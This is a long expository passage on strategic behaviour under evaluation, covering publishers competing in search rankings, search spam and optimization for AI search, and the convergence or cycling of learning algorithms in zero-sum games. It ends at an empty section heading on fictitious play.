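Björkegren and colleagues' method lets an institution include the burden on qualified candidates in its own objective. In the original exam, if the examiners count each point a qualified candidate gains through tricks as 0.3 of a wrong pass, the best cutoff is 73. It lets seven unqualified candidates through and reduces the burden from 55 points to 6. Examiners who care only about their own mistakes would still choose a cutoff of 80.

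## Competition for places in search rankings

Only one page can come first in a list of search results, so publishers of web pages respond to each other as well as to the search engine. In credit scoring, by contrast, one borrower's good score usually does not hurt other borrowers. In a *ranking game*, several publishers want their page to come first for the same query. The engine orders the pages by estimated relevance, each publisher sees the order and edits its page, and the engine orders them again.

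### Outbidding for first place

Suppose publishers A and B compete for a prize of 1, the value of holding first place for one round. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. An effort of x gives a page a relevance of x and costs x² per round, because each improvement costs more than the last. The more relevant page comes first, and a coin toss decides ties. The publishers take turns choosing their best response.

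| Move | A's effort | B's effort | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| B outbids A | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| A outbids B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| (five more bids) | … | … | … | … |
| A outbids B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.19 | −0.64 |
| B gives up | 0.9 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A relaxes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

Once A's effort reaches 0.9, B can rank first only with an effort of 1, which would cost the whole prize, so B does just as well by giving up. A then needs an effort of only 0.1 to stay first, and drops to that level. B outbids it with 0.2, and the cycle restarts. No pair of fixed efforts is a Nash equilibrium. Over the ten moves of a cycle, the first page has an average relevance of 0.54, and the publishers together spend 57 percent of the prize competing for it.

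In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) found the same cycle in a richer model. Each page and the ideal answer to the query are points in a space of possible content, and publishers incur a penalty for moving away from the page they originally wanted to write. In simulations with two publishers, most runs cycled forever. Nearly all the others stopped immediately because the publisher in second place couldn't overtake its rival in a single step.

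### Sharing traffic by relevance

The cycle arises because a tiny lead in relevance wins the whole prize. An engine can instead choose at random which page to show first, with probabilities that depend on relevance. Suppose A's share of the traffic is one half plus 0.4 times its lead over B. If A's effort is a and B's is b, A's payoff is

0.5 + 0.4a − 0.4b − a².

B's effort lowers A's payoff but doesn't change A's best effort. Each extra 0.1 of effort adds 0.04 to A's payoff through traffic. The effort itself subtracts 0.03 for the step from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.05 for the step from 0.2 to 0.3, so A should stop at 0.2 whatever B does. The same is true of B, and both settle at 0.2 after one move each.

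Madmon and colleagues prove that play always settles under such a *linear ranking function*, even if publishers make any edit that raises their payoff, not necessarily the best one. The proof uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever publisher has just moved. In the example it is 0.4a − a² + 0.4b − b². It can't exceed 0.08, so if publishers only make edits that gain them more than some minimum amount, eventually no such edits remain.

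They also study the *softmax* rule, which gives A a share of e^(βa)/(e^(βa) + e^(βb)). A larger β gives the more relevant page a larger share. With β = 5 in the example, A starts with 0.3, B replies with 0.5, A moves to 0.6, and B matches it. Neither would then gain by moving again.

| Rule | Play | Average relevance of the first page | Publishers' joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant page first | Cycles | 0.54 | 0.43 |
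| Linear | Settles at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | Settles at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The linear rule is stable here partly because it gives publishers little reason to improve their pages. That incentive weakens as more publishers compete, because with n publishers the slope can't exceed 1/n without making some shares negative. At one typical level of editing costs in the model, each publisher moves its page halfway from the original to the ideal answer when there are two publishers, but only a sixth of the way when there are ten.

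The simulations showed the same trade-off between publishers and users. They also showed that a softmax rule with a high β could give users more relevant results in the long run than always putting the most relevant page first, but the softmax rule is not guaranteed to converge. It converged in every reported comparison with two publishers, but Madmon and colleagues also constructed a case in which four successive edits, each of which benefits the publisher making it, lead back to the starting point.

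Ordering results by relevance doesn't always cause cycles. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) proved in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that any sequence of improvements under that rule ends in an equilibrium in their model. Authors in the model choose from a limited set of topics and can't keep outranking each other by ever smaller amounts.

Convergence is even harder when publishers compete for several queries with one page. Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024), in *Competitive Retrieval*, give an example with two publishers and three queries, in which a page scores best on a query when half its text is about that query. If both publishers split their pages evenly between the same two queries, neither can gain by changing. But from other starting points, best responses can cycle, because whichever two queries one publisher emphasizes, the other can win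 two queries by shifting its own emphasis.

### Topics that nobody covers

Search engines traditionally follow the *probability ranking principle*, which orders pages by their estimated probability of being relevant. For a fixed collection of pages, this gives users the best result for each query. But the ranking also affects which pages people write.

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) describes two publishers and two topics, with two thirds of searches on topic 1 and one third on topic 2. A publisher earns the share of searches for which its page comes first. If both write about topic 1, each earns one third. Switching to topic 2 would also earn one third, so neither has a reason to switch, and the third of users who search for topic 2 find nothing useful.

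Suppose a page can cover both topics, but is only 0.9 times as useful to a reader as a page about one. Against a page on topic 1 alone, the mixed page comes first only for topic 2 and earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so both publishers still write about topic 1. If the engine instead put the mixed page first in 35 percent of searches on topic 1, the mixed page would earn 0.9 × (0.35 × 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.51 against the page on topic 1. It would also be the best response to another mixed page, earning 0.45 where a page on topic 1 alone would earn 0.43. Both publishers would therefore cover both topics, and the average value to users would rise from 0.67 to 0.9. The engine would then not have to show a less relevant page first, because nobody would write the specialized page.

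Ben Basat and colleagues also prove limits on how much users can lose. When publishers write better on some topics than on others, ordering by relevance can lead to an equilibrium with barely half of the highest possible value to users. With two publishers, tossing a coin between pages of similar quality guarantees at least 59 percent of that value. But if each page covers one topic and both publishers write equally well, no ranking rule, randomized or not, can improve on the worst case of ordering by relevance.

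### Diversified results pages

Many queries have several meanings or aspects, so a search engine may be designed to list varied pages. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) studied how publishers respond. They assume that publishers know the ranking rule and earn more when their page, at its position in the list, is more useful to readers.

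One common ranking method rewards pages for *coverage*, or serving readers whose needs higher-ranked pages have not met. Suppose half of readers want content at 0 on a scale and half want content at 1. The first publisher does best with a compromise at 0.5. That leaves both groups equally dissatisfied, so the second publisher faces the same problem and also chooses 0.5. Reinman and colleagues prove that when readers' interests are symmetric in this way, all publishers write the same page, even though the rule was meant to produce variety.

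If three quarters of readers want 0 and one quarter want 1, the first publisher chooses 0.25. This serves the minority poorly, so the next publisher has a reason to write for them. But with three publishers and this mix of readers, the game has no equilibrium. Another common ranking method rewards *novelty*, or difference from the pages already listed. Under this method, the game always has an equilibrium with two publishers, in which their pages differ, but it may have none with three.

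As a remedy, Reinman and colleagues propose filling each position with the page that adds the most value for readers there, using the same measure that determines publishers' earnings. An equilibrium then always exists. The first publisher writes the best page for the top position, the second writes the best page given the first, and so on. No publisher lower down can gain by trying to displace a higher page. With the novelty measure, the pages in equilibrium differ, but with the coverage measure and symmetric readers, they are still identical. The theorem also doesn't show that publishers who edit by trial and error will reach the equilibrium.

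### Competitions among students

In real searches it is hard to tell which edits are responses to a ranking, so researchers run controlled competitions. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues had 52 students compete for 31 queries over eight rounds. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three queries, usually against four others, and earned course credit for ranking high. After each round the students saw everyone's texts and the order in which they ranked, but they never saw the ranking function.

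First place changed hands often. The most successful student won 11 of a possible 24 times, and most students held first place for at most three rounds in a row. Losing students copied the winners. Texts that eventually won had moved towards previous winners over several rounds on measures such as the share of the query's words that a text contained, whether they started with higher or lower values than those winners.

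Raifer and colleagues show why copying the winning page makes sense when the ranking rule is secret. Suppose a page's score rises with the number of times it uses the query's words, up to some unknown best number, and then falls. If a page that uses them four times loses to one that uses them eight times, its publisher can infer that the best number is above four. Using the words less often can't help, and moving towards eight is the safest change.

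The copying was regular enough to predict results. In rounds where the winner changed, a program that knew how each text had changed, but not the ranking function, correctly predicted whether a previous loser would win in 87.8 percent of cases. Predicting that they would all lose would have been right in 75.3 percent. The experiment may understate how much publishers copy, because the rules ranked exact duplicates last and the ranking function rewarded texts for differing from the example given to all competitors for a query.

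### Competitions among language models

Language models can take the students' place, which makes longer competitions practical. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran 30-round competitions for 30 queries, with four or five copies of the same small language model competing for each query. The copies differed only in their assigned personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

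The models' texts also became more alike over the rounds, and the models made smaller edits, so play came closer to settling than it did in the two-publisher example. In competitions among five copies of Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the texts were still distinct by the end. The researchers compared the models with students from an earlier competition, which had four students per query. By round seven, the last, an average of 3.8 of the four student texts were distinct, compared with 3.6 or 3.75 of the models' texts, depending on the prompt. That gap is small, but other measures also showed more similarity among the models' texts. Some of this similarity must come from using copies of one model, and competitors built on different models might produce more varied texts.

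Copying a winner can spread good content as well as tricks. When the models were forbidden to copy, human judges gave their texts slightly lower marks for quality and relevance in most rounds.

These models received only written instructions and past rankings. *RLRF* (2025) found that models trained on a ranker's feedback outperformed them. Publishers' rankings also depend on the wording of users' searches, which another model increasingly writes. In the simulations of *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), publishers found it harder to improve their rank by editing their pages when different types of system wrote the queries and ranked the pages.

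### Search spam

The models above leave out deception, but on the web, deceiving a search engine can be cheaper than improving a page. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign of quality, so people buy and trade links. Google's spam policies prohibit this, along with mass-produced pages that add nothing for users and pages that show the search engine different content from what visitors see. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. Paid links are allowed if the site labels them so that they don't count towards rankings.

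Spammers can exploit each signal that a search engine relies on. For example, established websites rank well, so some of them host other companies' advertising pages, such as casino reviews on a medical site. Google may penalize such pages, but in Europe it instead ranks that part of the site on its own merits.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized for search, contain more links that earn the publisher a commission, and show signs of lower text quality. Changes to the engines' ranking systems reduced spam noticeably, but the effect was mostly short-lived. This is consistent with publishers adapting to each change, although search results alone can't show what individual publishers were responding to.

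### Optimization for AI search

Chatbots and AI search engines answer questions directly and cite a few sources. Consultants now sell *generative engine optimization*, advice on becoming one of those sources. They often recommend adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box or machine-readable labels.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, tested this advice on 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collected over 90 days. Most answered questions about home internet in the United States. In that market, pages with a question list had 18 percent more citations than other pages. But when the researchers compared pages on the same website, those with a list had 3.4 percent fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Websites that were popular for other reasons were more likely to use question lists, so the first comparison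 mixed the effect of the lists with the effect of the websites' popularity.

Within a website, a paragraph that matched people's questions more closely by one standard deviation was associated with 15.5 percent more citations. But the measured features of pages explained only 2.8 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while which pages ChatGPT's own search retrieved explained 32 percent. ChatGPT rewrites each question into new searches every time, and publishers can't see those searches.

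The list of cited pages also keeps changing. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's citations across two-week periods and found that periods two weeks apart shared 40 percent of their within-website variation, while periods ten weeks apart shared 14 percent. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) describes earlier work by Grossman and colleagues in which sources changed when the researchers repeated a question or altered it slightly. The students could copy the last round's winner because the hidden rule stayed the same, but a publisher who copies a page that an AI engine cited last month may be copying a page that was cited by chance.

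A cited source may also contribute little to the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), which analyzed 602 prompts and more than 21,000 citations, found a sharp difference between how many sources an engine cites and how much each contributes. A company can also appear in an answer without being cited. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46 percent of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers had no supporting page, and experiments showed that brand names could change how it ranked products with identical descriptions. Well-known companies have an advantage that a small competitor can't gain by editing its website.

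Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' APIs, so the numbers may differ for the versions most people use. Their comparisons of pages are also observational, so although they show that question lists are not a reliable way to get cited, adding one might still help in some cases.

On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into those answers. Rewriting a page to answer people's questions better is still allowed.

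### A business school that reported false data

Universities can cheat in rankings even more directly, because they supply much of the data. The magazine U.S. News ranked the online MBA at Temple University's business school first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018. The school had reported that all its new students had submitted scores from the standard admission test, when only about a fifth had. It admitted the error in January 2018, and U.S. News withdrew the ranking.

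A linear rule wouldn't have prevented this. It keeps effort moderate only because further improvement eventually takes more effort than it is worth, and making a false number bigger takes almost no effort. The risk of being caught can deter such reports. A federal jury convicted the school's former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

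## Two learners that adapt to each other

When two learning algorithms compete, each is a target that responds to the other. Developers have trained Go and poker programs this way by having them play against themselves. In zero-sum games with finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists if the players can randomize, and a computer can find one efficiently. If both learners have low regret, their average strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies they play in each round can move steadily away from it.

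### Gradient steps in a simple game

Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player repeatedly moves its own number a little in the direction that currently helps it. With steps of size η, taken at the same time, the rule is

x → x − ηy,  y → y + ηx.

The new squared distance from the solution is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², which equals (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 percent each round, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 over 100 rounds.

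Smaller steps slow this growth but can't reverse it. Each step follows the tangent to a circle centered on the solution, so a step of any length ends outside that circle. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is the circle. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the players move around an ellipse.

### Why play keeps returning

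The circle is a special case of a theorem by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017). *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* studies *regularized learning* in continuous time. Each player keeps a running score for every action and chooses the mix of actions with the highest total score minus a penalty, which usually discourages relying on a single action. A continuous version of Hedge is one example. Whatever the opponent does, a player's average regret at time t is at most a constant divided by t. For Hedge with two actions and a learning rate of 1, the constant is ln 2, so average regret is below 0.007 by time 100.

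Even so, play doesn't settle if a two-player zero-sum game has a *fully mixed* equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof has two main steps.

1. **Volume is preserved.** The speed at which a player's scores change depends on the opponent's mix, not on the player's own scores. By Liouville's theorem, such a motion preserves volume. A cloud of starting scores can stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a point.
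2. **A distance from equilibrium is conserved.** For Hedge this is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, added over the two players. Its rate of change is the sum of each player's current payoff minus what that player's equilibrium mix would earn. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium payoffs cancel too, because a fully mixed equilibrium strategy earns the same against every opposing strategy. The differences between scores therefore stay bounded.

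Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that a cloud keeping its volume while it moves forever in a bounded region must eventually overlap places it has already been.

Suppose that in the earlier spam game, the filter checks for trick A with probability p and the spammer uses A with probability q. Under continuous Hedge, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. If p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the spammer shifts towards B, and q falls to 0.2 by the time p has fallen to 0.5. Then p falls to 0.2 while q returns to 0.5, and the second half of the cycle brings both back to their starting values.

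Without a fully mixed equilibrium, the distance shrinks at first. The probability of each action that no equilibrium uses falls toward zero, and play then cycles among the remaining actions. If the spammer also had a trick C that the filter always caught, the spammer would gradually abandon C but keep cycling between A and B. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

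### Outward drift and chaos

Real algorithms update in discrete steps, and their distance from equilibrium grows, as it does in the game xy. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, describe two proofs from 2018 that multiplicative weights moves away from any fully mixed equilibrium in a zero-sum game. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the players' strategies rises every round, and play approaches the edge of the strategy space, where some actions have almost no probability. Close to the equilibrium of the spam game, the players' log-odds follow the same update rule as in xy, with half the step size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium there doubles about every 555 rounds. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reports that play fluctuates erratically near the edge.

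Cheung and Piliouras also prove that the process is chaotic, in the sense that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. They measure the volume of a set of accumulated scores. Continuous learning would preserve this volume, but each discrete step multiplies it by at least 1 plus a constant times the squared step size. In the game xy, the gap between two starting points doubles in about 139 rounds when the step size η is 0.1 and in about 13,900 rounds when η is 0.01.

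The exponential growth can't continue in the interior of the strategy space. Each score changes by at most a fixed amount per round, so the volume can grow no faster than a power of the number of rounds. Some starting points in every cloud must therefore lead towards the edge.

This result is about the players' scores and implies less about their behavior. When a player chooses one action almost all the time, two very different scores can give that action probabilities of 99.9 and 99.99 percent, which an opponent could hardly tell apart. Instability also doesn't have to raise regret. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proves that gradient descent with a fixed step size has sublinear regret in zero-sum games with two actions per player, and the proof uses the fact that play moves away from equilibrium.

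### What an average can and can't do

A short calculation shows why the average converges. Let v be the minimizing player's average loss, which is also the other player's average gain.

1. The minimizing player's regret per round is v minus the lowest loss it could get against the opponent's average strategy.
2. The maximizing player's regret per round is the highest gain it could get against the minimizing player's average strategy, minus v.
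3. When the two are added, v cancels. What remains is the *duality gap* of the average strategies, meaning the total that the players could gain if each switched to a best response. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium.

If both players use Hedge with two actions for 10,000 rounds, each has a regret of at most 59, so the gap of their average strategies is at most 0.012. This bound applies only to the averages and doesn't limit how much the strategies change from one round to the next.

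The game xy has no limits on x and y, so the step size must be chosen more carefully. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, after 100 rounds the average play is 0.26 from the solution and the current play is 1.64 away. By 1,000 rounds, the spiral has grown enough that even the average is more than 1.4 away. With η = 0.01, the average over 10,000 rounds is within 0.027 of the solution.

People may also be affected by the current strategy, not just the average one. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

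If a game changes over time, the players' average strategies may not approach the equilibrium, even if the equilibrium stays fixed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for games that change in regular cycles, such as competition in seasonal markets. It also proves that play still returns near its starting point. For example, suppose the payoff alternates between xy and −xy, switching each time the players have gone a quarter of the way round the circle. From x = 1 and y = 0, they move to x = 0 and y = 1, go back the same way, and repeat. Both x and y average about 0.64, although the equilibrium is always zero.

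### Generative adversarial networks

Cycling became a practical concern with *generative adversarial networks*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator network produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to make its samples harder to distinguish.

In the simplest version, the game xy, every real sample is 0 and the generator always outputs x. The discriminator gives a sample s the score ys, and adjusts y to score generated samples higher than real ones. The difference between the scores is xy, and the generator adjusts x to lower it. When both take gradient steps simultaneously, x swings from one side of 0 to the other, a little farther each time.

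In real networks, the players adjust parameters that affect their outputs in complicated ways. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, model this as a *hidden* game, in which a smooth function converts each player's parameters into a strategy for an ordinary zero-sum game. They prove that play can still cycle in continuous time and that discrete steps push it outward.

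Learning in hidden games can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose a network with one parameter θ outputs θ², and the equilibrium requires an output of one half. At θ = 0, a tiny change in θ has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Flokas and colleagues prove that play can converge to such false solutions from a substantial share of starting points.

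The same network shows why averaging parameters is unreliable. Parameter values of 1 and −1 both give an output of 1, but their average, 0, gives an output of 0. The averaging result applies to strategies, so the equivalent here is to keep the old networks and pick one at random, as with the stable mixtures of retrained models. Flokas and colleagues prove that this method recovers the equilibrium in some hidden games with two strategies per player.

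They also cite experiments in which time-averaging worked well for many network designs, so the method can help where no theorem supports it. Their own simulation, a hidden game of Rock-Paper-Scissors, shows that networks that compete indirectly can cycle. It does not show how much of the difficulty in training real image generators comes from cycling.

### Extragradient and optimistic updates

The *extragradient* method makes current play converge by looking one step ahead. Each round has two parts.

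1. Both players take a trial step, to x − ηy and y + ηx.
2. They return to where they started and take the real step, using the slopes they measured at the trial point.

In the game xy, the real step gives

x → (1 − η²)x − ηy,  y → (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each round multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, and the distance falls to 0.61 of its initial value after 100 rounds. Because each player reacts to where the opponent is heading, the players move slightly inward as they rotate.

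However, every round requires measuring the slope twice. *Optimistic* methods measure it only once, because they predict the next slope from the last two. The optimistic gradient method uses twice the latest slope minus the one before, which assumes that the slope will change by as much as it just did. The table compares the methods after 100 rounds, starting at a distance of 1 with η = 0.1.

| Method | Slopes measured per player per round | Distance after 100 rounds |
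|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating gradient steps | 1 | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 0.61 |

Convergence is harder to guarantee when x and y are lists of probabilities, which can't go below zero. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the known rates. For both extragradient and the optimistic gradient method, the duality gap of current play shrinks as 1/√T, and no analysis can improve this rate for all games. Accelerated versions achieve 1/T. Faster, geometric convergence is also possible, but its speed depends on the game. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026), it is an open question whether any method can have a geometric rate that depends only on the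 number of actions.

Their own algorithm is an extragradient form of multiplicative weights. It first takes a trial step so large that it nearly reaches the best response, then takes a small real step. They prove that it converges geometrically when the equilibrium is unique, and in their experiments it matched or beat the optimistic gradient method. But they also prove that it doesn't guarantee low regret, so a player using it loses the usual protection against an opponent who follows some other rule.

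Optimistic learning also works in some games that aren't zero-sum. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves geometric convergence for a wider class of conflicts among several players, under a mild condition on the game.

### When optimism is slow

*Optimistic multiplicative weights* is Hedge with the most recent loss counted twice. When there are many actions, its average play has better guarantees than the optimistic gradient method's. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that its current play can converge arbitrarily slowly, even with two actions per player. Many researchers had expected a better analysis to show that it converges quickly. The table gives the row player's losses in their game, where δ is a small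 number. The column player tries to raise these losses.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row plays B | 0 | 1 |

When δ = 0.01, the row player plays A 99 percent of the time in equilibrium, and the column player plays A 49.5 percent of the time. Both learners start at 50 percent, and three stages follow.

1. The column player shifts towards B, which does well against a row player who often plays B. The row player then shifts almost entirely to A.
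2. The column player's A is now better than its B, but by at most δ per round. Returning to about 50 percent therefore takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. All this time, the row player's A outperforms its B, so A builds up a lead in total losses that is also proportional to 1/δ.
3. Once the column player is back at its equilibrium mix, the row player should start playing A slightly less. But A's lead is so large that reversing it takes about 1/δ more rounds. The column player keeps moving towards A and overshoots.

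The duality gap is then still above a fixed constant, however small δ is. Play eventually converges in ever smaller loops, but for any number of rounds, some choice of δ makes convergence too slow for the gap to be small by then. So no guarantee of a small gap can depend only on the numbers of actions and rounds.

The optimistic gradient method avoids this because it is *forgetful*. Once the probability of A reaches 1, it can't rise further, so the method discards any more evidence in A's favour. When the evidence turns against A, the probability can fall at once. Cai and colleagues connect this to an older puzzle about why regret matching⁺ performs much better than ordinary regret matching in large games such as poker, although their regret guarantees are similar. Regret matching⁺ corresponds to a gradient method, while the ordinary version relies on totals over the whole past.

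Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the slowness using the Kullback–Leibler divergence that continuous learning conserves. They study games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. With a small enough learning rate η, optimism lowers the divergence every round by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4. V measures how much the payoffs of each player's actions vary under that player's current mix, summed over the two players.

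For a player with two actions whose payoffs differ by D, this variance is p(1 − p)D², where p is the probability of one action. It is 0.25D² when p is 0.5, about 25 times smaller when p is 0.99, and about 2,500 times smaller when p is 0.9999. A learner that almost always chooses the same action therefore makes almost no progress, even if it is far from equilibrium.

Play spends more time in such places when the equilibrium itself is near the edge. If the equilibrium's least likely action has probability δ, the worst-case convergence rate contains a factor of about e^(−1/δ), which is 0.000045 for δ = 0.1 and 0.000000002 for δ = 0.05. A lower bound with the same kind of dependence shows that the slowness is not an artifact of the proof.

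How bad this is depends on how distance from equilibrium is measured. In the game above, suppose the row player always plays A and the column player always plays B. The column player is far from its equilibrium mix, but it could gain only δ by changing, and the row player could gain nothing. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in some games, every strategy pair in the first T rounds has probabilities far from their equilibrium values. But with two actions per player and a uniform start, the smallest duality gap seen so far still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. A player who only wants a strategy that is hard to exploit can use the one from the round with the smallest gap, if someone can calculate the gap.

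### Playing the running average

In a 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues found a simple way to turn convergence of the players' average strategies into convergence of their current strategies. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background and plays the average of all the strategies the algorithm has produced so far.

The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's latest recommendation, but the opponent played an average instead. If payoffs are linear in the strategies, the player can work this out. Let ū_t be the list of payoffs the player observes in round t, and u_1, u_2, … the payoffs against the opponent's separate recommendations. Then

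u_t = t·ū_t − (u_1 + … + u_{t−1}).

In the game xy, suppose the background algorithm for y recommends 1, 0.6 and 0.1. The player choosing y plays only the running averages, so the player choosing x observes 1, 0.8 and 0.567. That player recovers the hidden recommendations by calculating 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 3 × 0.567 − 1.6 = 0.1. Both background algorithms therefore behave exactly as if they were playing each other directly, and their recommendations may still be moving in loops.

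When optimistic multiplicative weights runs in the background, the duality gap after T rounds is at most 9.3/T for two players with ten actions each. After 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.01, and with a million actions each the gap is below 0.06. In the 2024 game on which the same algorithm did badly, the gap after 1,000 rounds is below 0.003 for every δ. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore too broad. Its theorem covers algorithms that choose directly from their total past losses, but an equal-weight average of all past recommendations isn't forgetful either, and it converges quickly.

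The guarantee holds only if all the players use the method. In case others don't, a player can monitor its own regret and switch to a standard algorithm if the regret grows faster than the theory allows. The method also adapts slowly, since after 10,000 rounds no probability can change by more than 0.0001 per round. If the game changes, the average still mostly reflects the old game.

Players who see only the payoff of the action they chose have to estimate the payoffs of their other actions. Cai and colleagues' version for this case plays the t-th strategy for a number of rounds proportional to t⁴, so the first ten strategies take more than 25,000 rounds. The gap then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/5). This was the fastest known rate, but cutting the gap to a tenth still takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

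Nor does the method work on the parameters of neural networks, because payoffs aren't linear in them.

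## Whether any learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomize. A common defence of the concept is that players who keep adjusting to each other will eventually reach one. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of low-regret learners do converge to equilibrium. In other games even the averages may never settle, and the only rules known to reach equilibrium in every game either search at random or require someone to know an equilibrium already.

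### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the opponent has used each action and best-responds to those frequencies. Berger credits Robinson with proving in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Miyasawa with a similar proof in 1961 for games with two actions per player. Convergence can be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan found zero-sum games with n actions in which, if ties between best responses are broken unfavorably, the error after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−1/n). At that rate, halving the error with ten actions takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

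Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) showed that fictitious play can fail to reach equilibrium once each player has three actions. In his example, Row and Column each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row scores a point if the numbers match. Column scores a point if its number is one below Row's, counting 3 as one below 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. The table shows fictitious play when both start with 1 and keep their current choice if it ties for best.

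| Rounds | Row | Column | Who scores | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Row | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 3 | Column | 2 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | Row | 4 |
| 8–14 | 3 | 2 | Column | 7 |
| 15–26 | 2 | 2 | Row | 12 |
| 27–45 | 2 | 1 | Column | 19 |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | Row | 29 |

After round 1, Column has seen only a 1, so it switches to 3. Row follows once Column's 3s outnumber its 1s, which happens after round 3. Column then moves to 2 once Row's 3s outnumber Row's 1s. Each switch has to overcome a longer history, so the runs keep growing. Shapley calculated that each run is eventually about 1.466 times as long as the one before, so the averages never settle. Row's share of 1s is 7 percent over the first 45 rounds but 43 percent over the first 74.

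The players score more in this cycle than they would in equilibrium. Somebody scores in every round of the cycle, whereas in equilibrium nobody scores in a third of the rounds. Each player's long-run average score moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium.

The outcome also depends on how play starts. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started fictitious play from random mixed strategies in a game of this type, and it reached equilibrium about a third of the time. People seem to do better than the algorithm. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, pairs of people repeatedly played three-by-three games, including one that theory predicted to be unstable. Their choices cycled strongly, but their average play was close to equilibrium in every version.

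### Players who don't know each other's payoffs

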